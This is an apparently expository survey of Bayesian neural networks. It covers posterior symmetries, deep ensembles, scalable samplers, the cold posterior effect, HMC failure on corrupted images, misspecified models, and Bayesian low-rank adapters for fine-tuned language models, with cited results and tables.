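Only disagreement between predictions can help in this way. Two settings of the weights may be far apart and still give the same predictions. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer with M units therefore has M! equivalent arrangements, and a posterior that covers all of them has a large spread in weights that adds nothing to the spread in predictions.

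Spare units create more of this freedom. If a network outputs (a + b) × max(0, x), enough data will fix a + b at 1 when that is the true value. With independent standard normal priors on a and b, the posterior for a alone is then normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. More data will not narrow it, even though the prediction is already certain at every x. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, works out the posterior for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and proposes counting this leftover spread as epistemic uncertainty. This is reasonable for describing knowledge about the weights, but someone who only wants predictions can ignore the spread.

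The spread of the weights and the spread of the predictions can move in opposite directions. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict properties of molecules, with a variational posterior over only the last layer's weights. When they increased the training set from 1% to 20% of the available data, the average standard deviation of those weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, yet the predictions became more certain. For a last layer with independent weights, the variance of the output is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight. The earlier layers had learned to put large feature values where the weights were well determined, so the poorly determined weights had little effect on the predictions. The pattern appeared on all six molecular datasets, but it comes from a simplified posterior and features learned alongside it,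 and an exact posterior need not behave the same way.

HMC chains showed a similar split between predictions and weights. Izmailov and colleagues used a diagnostic, R̂, that compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. A value near 1 means that the chains have covered the same regions. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an R̂ below 1.1, and on the film reviews 98% did. Some individual weights had a very large R̂, so the chains had not covered the same regions of weight space. For a fixed amount of compute, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that a single chain can move through connected regions that contain many different functions.

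A Gaussian around one network may miss some of these functions. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, examined this with a network whose posterior predictive they could calculate exactly. They restricted the inner weights to 200,000 random candidates and kept a Gaussian prior on the last layer, which makes the predictive distribution a weighted sum of Gaussians, one per candidate. In many cases several candidates fitted the training data well but predicted clearly different values for a new input, so the predictive distribution had several peaks. A denser set of candidates might have filled the gaps between the peaks, but a narrow Gaussian around any one candidate would still have been too certain. With ten input features, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably. In larger problems, when the last layer had about as many weights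 as there were training examples, often only one candidate did.

### Whether a deep ensemble approximates the posterior

Izmailov and colleagues object to the common view that deep ensembles are non-Bayesian because they have no explicit posterior. In their experiment, the ensemble was closer to HMC than variational inference was, on both agreement and total variation, even though variational inference is Bayesian by design. The ensemble was about as close as SGLD. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) sets out assumptions under which an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method, and derives a variational posterior that one can add to an ordinary ensemble after training.

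*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that an ensemble is a Bayesian posterior under a prior chosen to fit the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. The prior that makes the observed data most probable puts all its probability on the best-fitting parameter settings, because an average of likelihoods can't exceed the largest one. If several trained networks fit equally well, a prior with an equal spike on each gives a posterior with the same equal spikes, which is an ensemble. The argument works, but the prior loses its usual meaning, since nobody could have written down those spikes before training.

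However, Rügamer agrees with critics that the distribution an ensemble represents is not in general the posterior, and cites *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023). That paper describes ensembles and variational methods within a single theory, in which training optimises a probability distribution over weights, and uses it to explain why ensembles often do better than standard variational inference. The methods can still give different answers. Adding members to an ensemble gives a better estimate of where training tends to end up, which depends on the optimiser and the starting weights as well as on the posterior.

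Rügamer identifies a case in which the posterior and an ensemble do match. If the network has exactly as many hidden units as the true function needs, and the amount of data goes to infinity, the posterior becomes a set of equal spikes on the rearrangements of one solution, and the ensemble's members end up on the same spikes. But the networks at these spikes all compute the same function, so neither the posterior nor the ensemble predicts better than a single network.

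The HMC comparison measures what matters for prediction, and it shows that an ensemble is a fair approximation to the posterior on CIFAR-10, though the ensemble was still clearly farther from HMC than HMC chains were from each other. An ensemble fails completely when the posterior has one broad peak and there is little data, as in the one-weight classifier.

### Networks with millions of weights

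The 2021 experiment did not settle whether sampling could be practical. The first 50 samples of each chain, which were discarded, alone took 3.5 million epochs. Later methods save most of the compute by starting each chain at a trained network. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 73 million weights on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, then sampled for another 60. Their chain goes through the batches of training data in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the error from using batches. A penalty keeps each weight close to its trained value, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the samples describe the posterior near one solution only.

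In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) sample the posterior with a particle that moves at a constant speed and changes only its direction. They add no artificial noise because the random choice of batches already makes the gradients noisy. This noise is much larger for some weights than for others, and they prove that this unevenness pulls the chain away from the posterior. Rescaling each weight by the size of its noise removes most of the error. The sampler also rejects steps with unusually large energy errors, and without this safeguard it failed on large networks.

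The next table gives the results for the largest image classifiers. The Vision Transformer classified photographs from Imagenette, which has ten classes. The largest network is compared with a single network whose weights were averaged over the last epochs of training.

| Network | Weights | Compared with | Log loss: comparison | Log loss: sampled | Accuracy: comparison | Accuracy: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
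| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | 0.303 | 0.260 | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| Vision Transformer | 22 million | Deep ensemble | 0.986 | 0.771 | 76.9% | 77.3% |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | One network | 0.562 | 0.309 | 89.4% | 89.8% |

The improvement is mostly in log loss, with small gains in accuracy. For the largest network, calibration error fell from 0.014 to 0.005. These comparisons omit temperature scaling, which might have achieved part of the log-loss gain with almost no compute. On ResNet-18, an older cyclical sampler did as well as the new one, with a log loss of 0.258, so the advantage over the ensemble there doesn't depend on the newer method.

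Paulin and colleagues point out that their accuracy of 89.8% after 90 epochs is higher than the 89.6% that HMC reached after 60 million. But their network had about 270 times as many weights, and they trained it on all 50,000 images. The comparison shows that local sampling can produce good predictions with little compute, but not that local samples represent the whole posterior. Neither group ran HMC on its large networks to check.

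In their 2026 position paper, Sommer and Rügamer use these three results and one on a fine-tuned language model to argue that sampling is about to overtake the other approximations. They are advocates of sampling, and two of the three results come from their own group. Paulin and colleagues needed twice the training time, not the one-to-one ratio the position paper reports, though this is still a small multiple compared with 2021. In a test on a small regression problem, using networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, one chain with 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time.

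Critics object that nobody can tell whether a chain in so many dimensions has reached its long-run distribution. Sommer and Rügamer agree, and describe sampling as an approximation too. They defend it because it imposes fewer assumptions on the posterior's shape and often predicts better. They recommend running many short chains from separately trained networks, rather than the single long chains emphasized in 2021. This amounts to a deep ensemble with sampling around each member.

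### The cost of prediction

Reducing the computation needed for sampling doesn't reduce the computation needed for prediction, because every new image still has to pass through every sampled network. A prediction from the 2021 posterior therefore takes 720 times as much computation as a prediction from one network. According to Sommer and Rügamer, prediction with recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary one, and they regard this as the main practical obstacle once sampling works well. The sampled networks also have to be stored. At four bytes per weight, one copy of the 73-million-weight network takes about 0.3 gigabytes, and a thousand copies take about 300.

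Researchers often save space by keeping only every tenth or hundredth sample. Sommer and Rügamer advise against this because disk space is cheap and nobody knows in advance which samples will matter. Estimating a rare outcome takes more samples than estimating an average prediction. They recommend storing every sample and then distilling them into a smaller set of networks, or another compact model, that gives nearly the same predictions, though they list this distillation as an open problem. A single network trained to reproduce only the averaged probabilities would lose the difference between the two hospital patients in the earlier example.

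## When the posterior predicts worse than a single network

The sampled posterior predicted better than a single trained network on ordinary test photographs, but two other results seem to count against averaging over the posterior. In 2020, researchers found that a sampled posterior did worse than a single network unless they artificially sharpened it. In 2021, the sampled posterior that had done well on ordinary photographs did badly on noisy and blurred ones.

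### Posterior temperature

One sharpens a posterior by raising its density to a power, 1/T, where T is the posterior temperature:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. A T below 1 gives a narrower, "cold" posterior, and a T above 1 gives a flatter, "warm" one. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. Posterior temperature is unrelated to temperature scaling.

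For the coin that landed heads three times, the posterior under a uniform prior is proportional to θ³. At T = 0.1 it becomes proportional to θ³⁰, and the predicted probability of heads rises from 0.80 to 0.97, as it would after thirty heads in thirty tosses. At T = 10 the probability falls to 0.57. Cooling counts every observation 1/T times. It also narrows the prior, because a Gaussian prior with variance s² becomes one with variance T × s². Some researchers cool only the likelihood, which in variational inference means multiplying the KL term by a number below 1.

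If the prior and the likelihood are right, the posterior at T = 1 has the lowest expected log loss, so cooling can't improve predictions on average. If cooling consistently helps, something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the computation.

### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They augmented the data by randomly flipping images and shifting them by a few pixels, and gave each weight a standard normal prior. They ran a stochastic-gradient sampler for 1,500 epochs and, after the first 150, kept one network every 50 epochs, which gave them 27 to average.

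At T = 1, the posterior average had an accuracy of 88.2% and a log loss of 0.358, while a single network trained in the ordinary way had an accuracy of 92.2%. Temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved the average's accuracy and log loss, and at T = 0.0001 it was still better than the single network. Lower temperatures also reduced expected calibration error. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

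The comparison with a single network is less informative at very low temperatures, because the sampled networks are close to ordinary trained ones, and averaging several of those usually improves predictions regardless of the theory behind it. Wenzel and colleagues themselves said that deep ensembles might be more practical.

Other researchers had been cooling posteriors for years, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues listed several earlier papers, including one in which a programming mistake set the temperature to 1/√n, about 0.004 for 50,000 images. They knew of no published work in which a deep network's posterior predicted well at T = 1.

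They first checked the computation. Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 made little difference, and temperatures below 1 still predicted best. Extrapolating to an infinite number of sampled networks lowered the log loss at T = 1 only to 0.341. They also ran their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on small networks, using artificial data generated from the prior and model. Both samplers predicted best at T = 1, as the theory requires. This showed that the sampler worked on small problems, but not that it was accurate for ResNet-20. For the large networks, they relied on diagnostics that compare the sampler's random motion with its theoretical distribution.

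### Data augmentation

Data augmentation and batch normalisation both break the assumption that the likelihood is a product over the training examples. When Wenzel and colleagues removed both, the effect shrank. Accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, and log loss was almost identical at the two temperatures. They called the result slightly inconclusive but thought it unlikely that either technique explained the effect, partly because it also appeared in their film-review network, which used neither.

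Izmailov and colleagues, who ran HMC on the same kind of network, took Wenzel's code and switched the two features on and off separately. In the runs without batch normalisation, they used a substitute that treats each image independently.

| | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
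| Substitute, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Substitute, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whether or not the network used batch normalisation. The accuracy of 84.3% in the last row is well below the 87.1% that Wenzel's group reported without augmentation, so these runs are sensitive to details of the sampling, but the reversal is large.

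The film-review result did not hold up well either. With the default settings of Wenzel's code, Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% originally reported. They also ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss, while colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE.

Augmentation might call for cooling because the network sees many altered copies of each photograph, but the formula counts all the copies together as one image. If a flipped photograph were as informative as a new one, the data set would be twice as large as the formula assumes, and T = 1/2 would correct the count. But altered copies are not independent, so nobody knows the right factor. Wenzel's group analysed augmentation as an average over random alterations and concluded that the count should not change. Nabarro and colleagues (2022)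 found that the effect can persist even when the model handles augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. Augmentation therefore explains most of what happened in the 2020 image experiment, but not every cold posterior.

### A likelihood that allows for too much noise

Another explanation is that the likelihood allows for more label noise than the data contain. Estimating a mean shows how cooling could then help. Suppose we take n measurements and assume that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 1/3. Under a flat prior, the posterior variance is 1/n, nine times the actual variance of the average. Setting T = 1/9 corrects this.

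Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, made the corresponding calculation for classifiers. Suppose that, before seeing an image's label, every combination of probabilities for 100 classes is equally plausible. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the observed class a probability of (1 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 2%, after one label. People who label photographs are right far more often than that. With C classes and temperature T, the probability becomes

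(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

which is 50% at T = 0.01 and 91% at T = 0.001 for 100 classes. The paper's alternative leaves the temperature at 1 and reduces the pseudo-count of 1 that Laplace's rule gives each class that was not observed. Reducing it to 0.01 raises the probability of the observed class to 2/2.99, or 67%.

The calculation assumes that the network can set the probabilities for each image separately and that the prior over them is flat. A Gaussian prior on weights need not have this effect. Izmailov and colleagues thought that their wide prior favoured very confident classifiers, which is the opposite problem. When Wenzel's group drew random networks from their prior, each one typically gave most of its probability to the same few classes for every photograph. So the 2% figure shows how a likelihood could allow for too much noise, but not how much noise a particular network's prior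 allows for.

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the selection of benchmark images has a similar effect. If three people label each image independently, and the data set keeps only images on which they agree, the chance of seeing a given label is its probability cubed. The correct likelihood is then the usual one cubed, which is equivalent to T = 1/3 on the likelihood. This kind of selection does happen, but it can't be the main cause of the 2020 image result, because the photographs were the same with and without augmentation and only the augmented runs benefited from cooling.

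If the likelihood is wrong, a cold posterior may be an ordinary posterior for a better model. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that every tempered posterior is the exact posterior for some other combination of likelihood and prior. To see how this can work, write Z(x, θ) for the sum of p(y | x, θ)^(1/T) over all the classes y. Then

p(y | x, θ)^(1/T) = [p(y | x, θ)^(1/T) / Z(x, θ)] × Z(x, θ)

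The part in brackets sums to one over the classes, so it is a proper likelihood. The remaining factor depends on θ but not on the label, so we can move it into the prior. At T = 1/2, Z is 0.82 for a setting of θ that gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 for a setting that gives them equal probabilities. Cooling therefore amounts to using a sharper likelihood and a prior that favours settings that are confident on the training inputs. This prior is unusual because it depends on those inputs. The equivalence covers only the posterior, since people who use cold posteriors still make predictions with the original, unsharpened probabilities.

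Zhang also proved that a wrong model produces the cold posterior effect only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits, meaning it fits the training data too loosely. Cooling makes the posterior fit the training data more closely, so it can't help a posterior that already fits them too closely. This agrees with the results on augmentation, since randomly altered photographs are harder to fit than fixed ones.

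### Priors and approximations

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the problem, but found no simple fix. They tried Gaussian priors with a wide range of variances, and temperatures well below 1 worked best for all of them. The effect also grew with the depth and width of the network. Fortuin and colleagues (2022) used priors that allow occasional large weights, which improved predictions and weakened the effect in some networks.

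The evidence for a bad prior is perhaps strongest in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) sampled networks that predict the future reward of each action, without data augmentation. Across a set of simplified video games, colder posteriors earned more reward, even in the game for which the researchers had tuned their settings at T = 1. This is surprising because a program that underestimates its uncertainty should explore too little. The weights of ordinarily trained networks included many more large values than a Gaussian would produce. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, matched the weights better, and using it as the prior improved performance. The likelihood was also wrong, since the prediction errors followed neither the Gaussian distribution that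 such methods assume nor the logistic one that some researchers prefer.

The last possible explanation is crude approximation. In a stochastic-gradient sampler, temperature only multiplies the variance of the added noise, so at T = 0 the sampler becomes ordinary gradient descent. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) uses this connection to turn a deep ensemble into a posterior sampler. The members are trained in parallel as usual, but with noise added to each, and in the long run they become samples from the posterior. A cold posterior lies between the ensemble and the full posterior. If the sampler's errors make the samples too spread out, as they did for the single weight with a large step size, lowering T partly cancels them.

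Variational inference can make predictions too uncertain, even though it usually makes the weights look too certain. Odgers and colleagues (2026) showed this for the version with an independent Gaussian for each weight. For example, suppose two weights each have posterior variance 1 and a correlation of −0.9, because the data fix their sum fairly well. The best independent Gaussians have variance 0.19 each, so the sum has variance 0.38 under the approximation, but its true variance is 0.2. Predictions for inputs like the training data depend on the sum, so they are too uncertain, and a temperature of about 0.5 would correct them.

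Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the influence of priors and approximations directly. They trained image classifiers on three data sets, without augmentation, using seven approximate methods and four kinds of prior (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t). For each combination they varied T from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of prior made little difference, and the curves for the four priors mostly overlapped. The method and the temperature usually mattered more:

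- The two variational methods had a pronounced cold posterior effect, and had the weakest overall performance even at their best temperatures.
- The Laplace approximation gave mixed results, with good log loss but poor ECE.
- Ensembles whose members push each other apart were much less sensitive to temperature, and often matched or beat a single network. They were slightly more sensitive when the push acted on the members' predictions than when it acted on their weights.

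The practical advice is to choose the method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data, and consider the shape of the prior last. The study does not show that priors are unimportant in general. Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's scale fixed, tested only simple priors on individual weights, and did not include a sampler that converges to the exact posterior. They also selected training settings by accuracy, which may have hurt the uncertainty measures. Fortuin's earlier gains came from sampling, and his variational runs were similarly insensitive to the prior, so some approximations may be too crude to benefit from a better prior.

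These experiments give little reason to think that the exact posterior of an ordinary image classifier needs cooling when there is no data augmentation, but good reason to expect that an approximation that takes little compute will need it.

### Corrupted photographs

The other result is harder to dismiss because it comes from the most accurate sampling available. Izmailov and colleagues tested their HMC networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five intensities. The table gives the average accuracy over all corruptions and intensities.

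| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 76.4% |

On corrupted images, HMC lost its whole advantage over the single network and did much worse than every other method. At the highest intensities of corruption, the single network was better. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was right 69% of the time and HMC 44%. The cyclical sampler, whose predictions were closest to HMC's, was less robust than plain SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggested that good results on corrupted images may be a sign of a poor approximation. Before this, researchers had often taken such results as a sign that an approximate Bayesian method was working.

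The problem also appeared on a much smaller network trained on handwritten digits. With strong noise added to the test images, an ordinary network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC sample only about 20%. Sampled networks are individually worse than trained ones even on clean images. Averaging their predictions more than makes up for this when the images are clean, but not when there is enough noise.

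### Weights that the training data leave free

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data say nothing about. Pictures of handwritten digits have black borders, so a pixel in the corner has the value zero in every training image. Consider a weight w that connects this pixel to a unit in the first hidden layer. It always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If its prior is independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

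p(w, other weights | D) ∝ p(w) × [p(other weights) p(D | other weights)]

The posterior for w is therefore the same as its prior, however many digits are in the training set. HMC samples w from that prior. The MAP estimate of w is zero, the prior's peak, because weight decay shrinks w and the training data don't affect it.

On clean test images this makes no difference, since w still multiplies zero. But suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to 100 border pixels, and that the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.447, as in the HMC experiment on photographs. In each sampled network, the input of every hidden unit then changes by the sum of 100 products of noise and random weights, which has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The noise doesn't affect the MAP network.

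A ReLU unit passes on only positive inputs, so these disturbances don't cancel in the average even though the random weights have mean zero. If a unit's input would have been zero without the noise, its average output is now about 1.8, and the later layers receive signals that have nothing to do with the digit. In a model that is linear in its weights, the disturbances do cancel, and the average prediction is the same as the MAP prediction.

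Pixels that are always black are only a special case. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the same value in every training image. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

During training the last term is always zero, so the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference, which keeps its prior spread. Noise that makes the two pixels unequal is then multiplied by this random difference. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved this more generally for Gaussian priors. In any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, the first layer's weights keep their prior distribution, while the MAP estimate sets them to zero. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the image, the same holds for the patches the filter covers.

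By this explanation, noise should do more damage than rotating or shifting the image. Adjacent pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and noise destroys this similarity while rotations and shifts mostly keep it. In the experiments, noise was among the worst corruptions for the sampled posterior, and rotations and shifts were among the mildest. The researchers also added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hurt the sampled posterior badly but had almost no effect on the MAP network. Noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most affected both about equally.

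A deep ensemble avoids this problem because each member is roughly a MAP estimate. It needs weight decay to do so, since the unused weights would otherwise stay at their random starting values.

Cooling should help, because it reduces the prior variance of an unused weight in proportion to T. At T = 0.01, the disturbance of 4.5 in the example falls to 0.45. On the small digit network, HMC at T = 0.001 performed as well as ordinary training. But when Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried T = 0.01 across many corruptions, cooling improved performance under some kinds of noise, worsened it under brightness changes, and gave little improvement on average.

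A prior designed for the problem worked better. It gives the first layer's weights a covariance proportional to that of the training inputs, plus a small constant, so that weights have little freedom in directions where the inputs do not vary. It uses the training images but not their labels. This prior brought the sampled posterior close to deep ensembles in several tests, particularly on noise and on photographs from a different collection. But the MAP network was still better on images with altered contrast, and the new prior alone made little difference for one network trained on digits.

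It is debatable whether the posterior made a mistake here. Clean digits contain no evidence that a bright corner is meaningless, so under the stated prior a large spread in the corner's weight is the correct conclusion. People know that specks at the edge of a picture don't change the digit, but the prior did not include that knowledge. The MAP estimate also has no evidence for setting the weight to zero, but zero happens to be the right guess for noise. If the corner pixel carried useful information in new images, neither method could use it, though only the posterior would represent the uncertainty. Representing that uncertainty did not give HMC good probabilities in the tests on corrupted photographs, where both its log loss and its accuracy were poor.

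The same argument applies to very small training sets, where many combinations of inputs stay constant by chance. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that sampled posteriors can then predict worse than the MAP estimate, even though averaging is usually expected to help most when data is scarce.

### When no setting is right

A posterior can also fail by becoming too certain. Pedro Domingos and Thomas Minka, among others, described how this happens when the model contains no good setting. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the model allows only 0.3 and 0.8, with equal prior probability. Before any tosses, the average prediction is 0.55, with an expected log loss of 0.678, against 0.673 for the true probability. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, 0.8 is about 6,000 times as probable as 0.3 under the posterior. The prediction is now 0.8, and its expected log loss is 0.778.

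More data has made the predictions worse. The posterior concentrates on the setting closest to the truth in KL divergence, and this concentration doesn't show that even the closest setting is bad. A fixed average with a weight of 0.6 on 0.8 and 0.4 on 0.3 would predict exactly 0.6. Bayes' rule doesn't keep such an average, because it assumes that only one of the two settings is true.

The remedy here is to warm the posterior rather than cool it. At 100 tosses, a temperature of about 22 would give the two settings almost exactly the weights 0.6 and 0.4. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017) developed SafeBayes, which chooses a temperature from the data to slow down a posterior that concentrates too fast. Wenzel and colleagues noted that statisticians who worry about wrong models had mostly studied temperatures above 1. Zhang's condition reconciles this with the cold posterior effect, since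 cooling can help only a posterior that underfits, and the coin's posterior overfits.

A wrong noise level has a similar effect on intervals. If we assume that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 3, the posterior for the mean is three times too narrow. Its 95% interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time, however many measurements there are. When the model is wrong, the posterior still becomes a narrow bell curve, but its width no longer matches the error of the estimate as it does in the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. Here T = 9 would restore the 95% coverage.

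Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues note that the corrupted images are a different case. Their family of networks did contain a good setting of the weights, since the MAP estimate found it. The posterior failed because it did not concentrate at all in some directions. In both failures, the posterior depends entirely on the assumed model and prior, and more data of the same kind would not help. A million more tosses would make the model more certain of 0.8, and a million more clean digits would leave the corner weights as random as before.

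Point estimation is not safer in general. In the coin example, maximum likelihood also gives 0.8, because 0.8 has a higher likelihood than 0.3 whenever more than about 56% of the tosses are heads. Wenzel and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that averaging can beat a plug-in prediction even when the model is wrong. Allowing every value of θ from 0 to 1 fully fixes the coin model. Nobody can list the missing settings for a neural network, so the faults appear only when someone compares its predictions with data it was not trained on, including the kind of data it will be used on.

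## Fine-tuned language models

The image classifiers in the last two sections had at most 73 million weights. Language models have billions, and ten sampled copies of a model with 7 billion weights would take about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But people who adapt a language model to a task usually train a small add-on called an adapter instead of changing all the model's weights, and the adapter is small enough that a posterior over it alone is feasible.

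### Low-rank adaptation

The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a language model's layers multiply their input by a large matrix of weights, W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one.

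The Bayesian version replaces the single trained adapter with a distribution over A and B and averages the predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, A, B) p(A, B | D) dA dB

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 using an adapter with only 4.48 million trainable weights. Ten sampled adapters of that size take up less than 200 megabytes. A full covariance matrix for the adapter would still have 20 trillion entries, so practical methods simplify the posterior further.

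This posterior treats W₀ as known, so it can represent uncertainty about what the fine-tuning examples leave undetermined, but not about what the model learned in pretraining. Some of its spread is irrelevant to predictions, since doubling A and halving B gives the same product.

### What fine-tuning does to the probabilities

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares point estimates with several adapter posteriors on a common set of tasks. One task is Winogrande, in which the model chooses between two ways to fill a gap in a sentence. In one example, Ian offers to eat Dennis's tripe stew because one of them hates intestine, and the model must choose which. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, was fine-tuned on the small training set of 640 examples. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but its log loss on the test questions worsened from 1.66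 to 2.61.

A model that always gave both fillers a probability of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69. The fine-tuned model was right three times out of four, but its log loss was almost four times as high. If nearly all of that loss came from the 24% of questions it got wrong, it typically gave the correct answer on those questions a probability of about one in 50,000.

The cause is probably the same as in the single-weight classifier, whose confidence kept rising during training. Training ran for 5,000 steps of four examples each, or about 31 passes through the 640 examples. Weight decay improved the log loss only to 2.35.

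### Ways to get a distribution over the adapter

Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation described earlier to a trained adapter, using Kronecker factoring and a linearised network. The approximation can be poor when the adapter is very confident, because the curvature of the log loss is close to zero where the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The data then hardly constrain the Gaussian, and the prior determines its width. That may be why Laplace-LoRA was so unreliable in the benchmark. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen3-8B with Laplace-LoRA was right 88% of the time but had an ECE of 0.43, because its confidence was far too low.

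BLoB, short for Bayesian LoRA by Backprop, learns the distribution during fine-tuning. It is a form of variational inference that gives every entry of A its own mean and standard deviation, and keeps a single value for every entry of B. Each training step draws fresh standard normal noise ε and uses the weights

W = W₀ + B(M + S × ε)

where M holds the means, S holds the standard deviations, and the multiplication by ε is entry by entry. Because ε doesn't depend on M or S, ordinary gradients can adjust both. Training maximises the log likelihood minus β times the KL divergence from a standard normal prior, so a β below 1 gives a cold posterior of the kind discussed in the last section. At prediction time, Samplawski and colleagues averaged over ten draws. ScalaBL, a variant by some of the same researchers, puts the randomness in only r numbers per layer, placed between B and A. With a rank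 of 8, that is eight standard deviations per layer instead of tens of thousands.

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to a trained adapter. It first rewrites the adapter so that directions its B matrix amplifies strongly get less noise. A binary search then finds the largest overall noise level that keeps the log loss on a reference data set within a small tolerance of its original value (0.3% in the benchmark). The result has the form of a posterior, but the tolerance, rather than Bayes' rule, determines its width.

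Monte Carlo dropout needs the fewest changes. Dropout is a common training method that sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero at every step and scales up the rest. People normally switch it off for predictions. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued that training with dropout is a kind of variational inference, so one can leave it on, run the model several times and average the results. The benchmark used a dropout rate of 0.1, so a weight w acts as zero one time in ten and as w/0.9 otherwise, which gives it a standard deviation of w/3. The standard deviation is a third of the weight whether the model has trained on 160 examples or 10,000, whereas a posterior would usually narrow with more data.

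### Temperature scaling against the posteriors

Temperature scaling leaves the trained adapter as it is and only rescales its output scores z:

p(y | x) = softmax(z / T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant T, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out examples. With two options and a score gap of 10, the model's confidence is 0.99995. Dividing the scores by T = 8 lowers it to 0.78.

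Winogrande has training sets of several sizes and a shared test set, so it shows how the methods depend on the amount of training data. The table gives the test log loss for Qwen3-8B. The last row is a simple baseline from outside the benchmark. It keeps the point estimate's answers and gives each one a confidence equal to the point estimate's overall accuracy.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
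|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate (MLE) | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.99 | 2.37 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Training-free (TFB) | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
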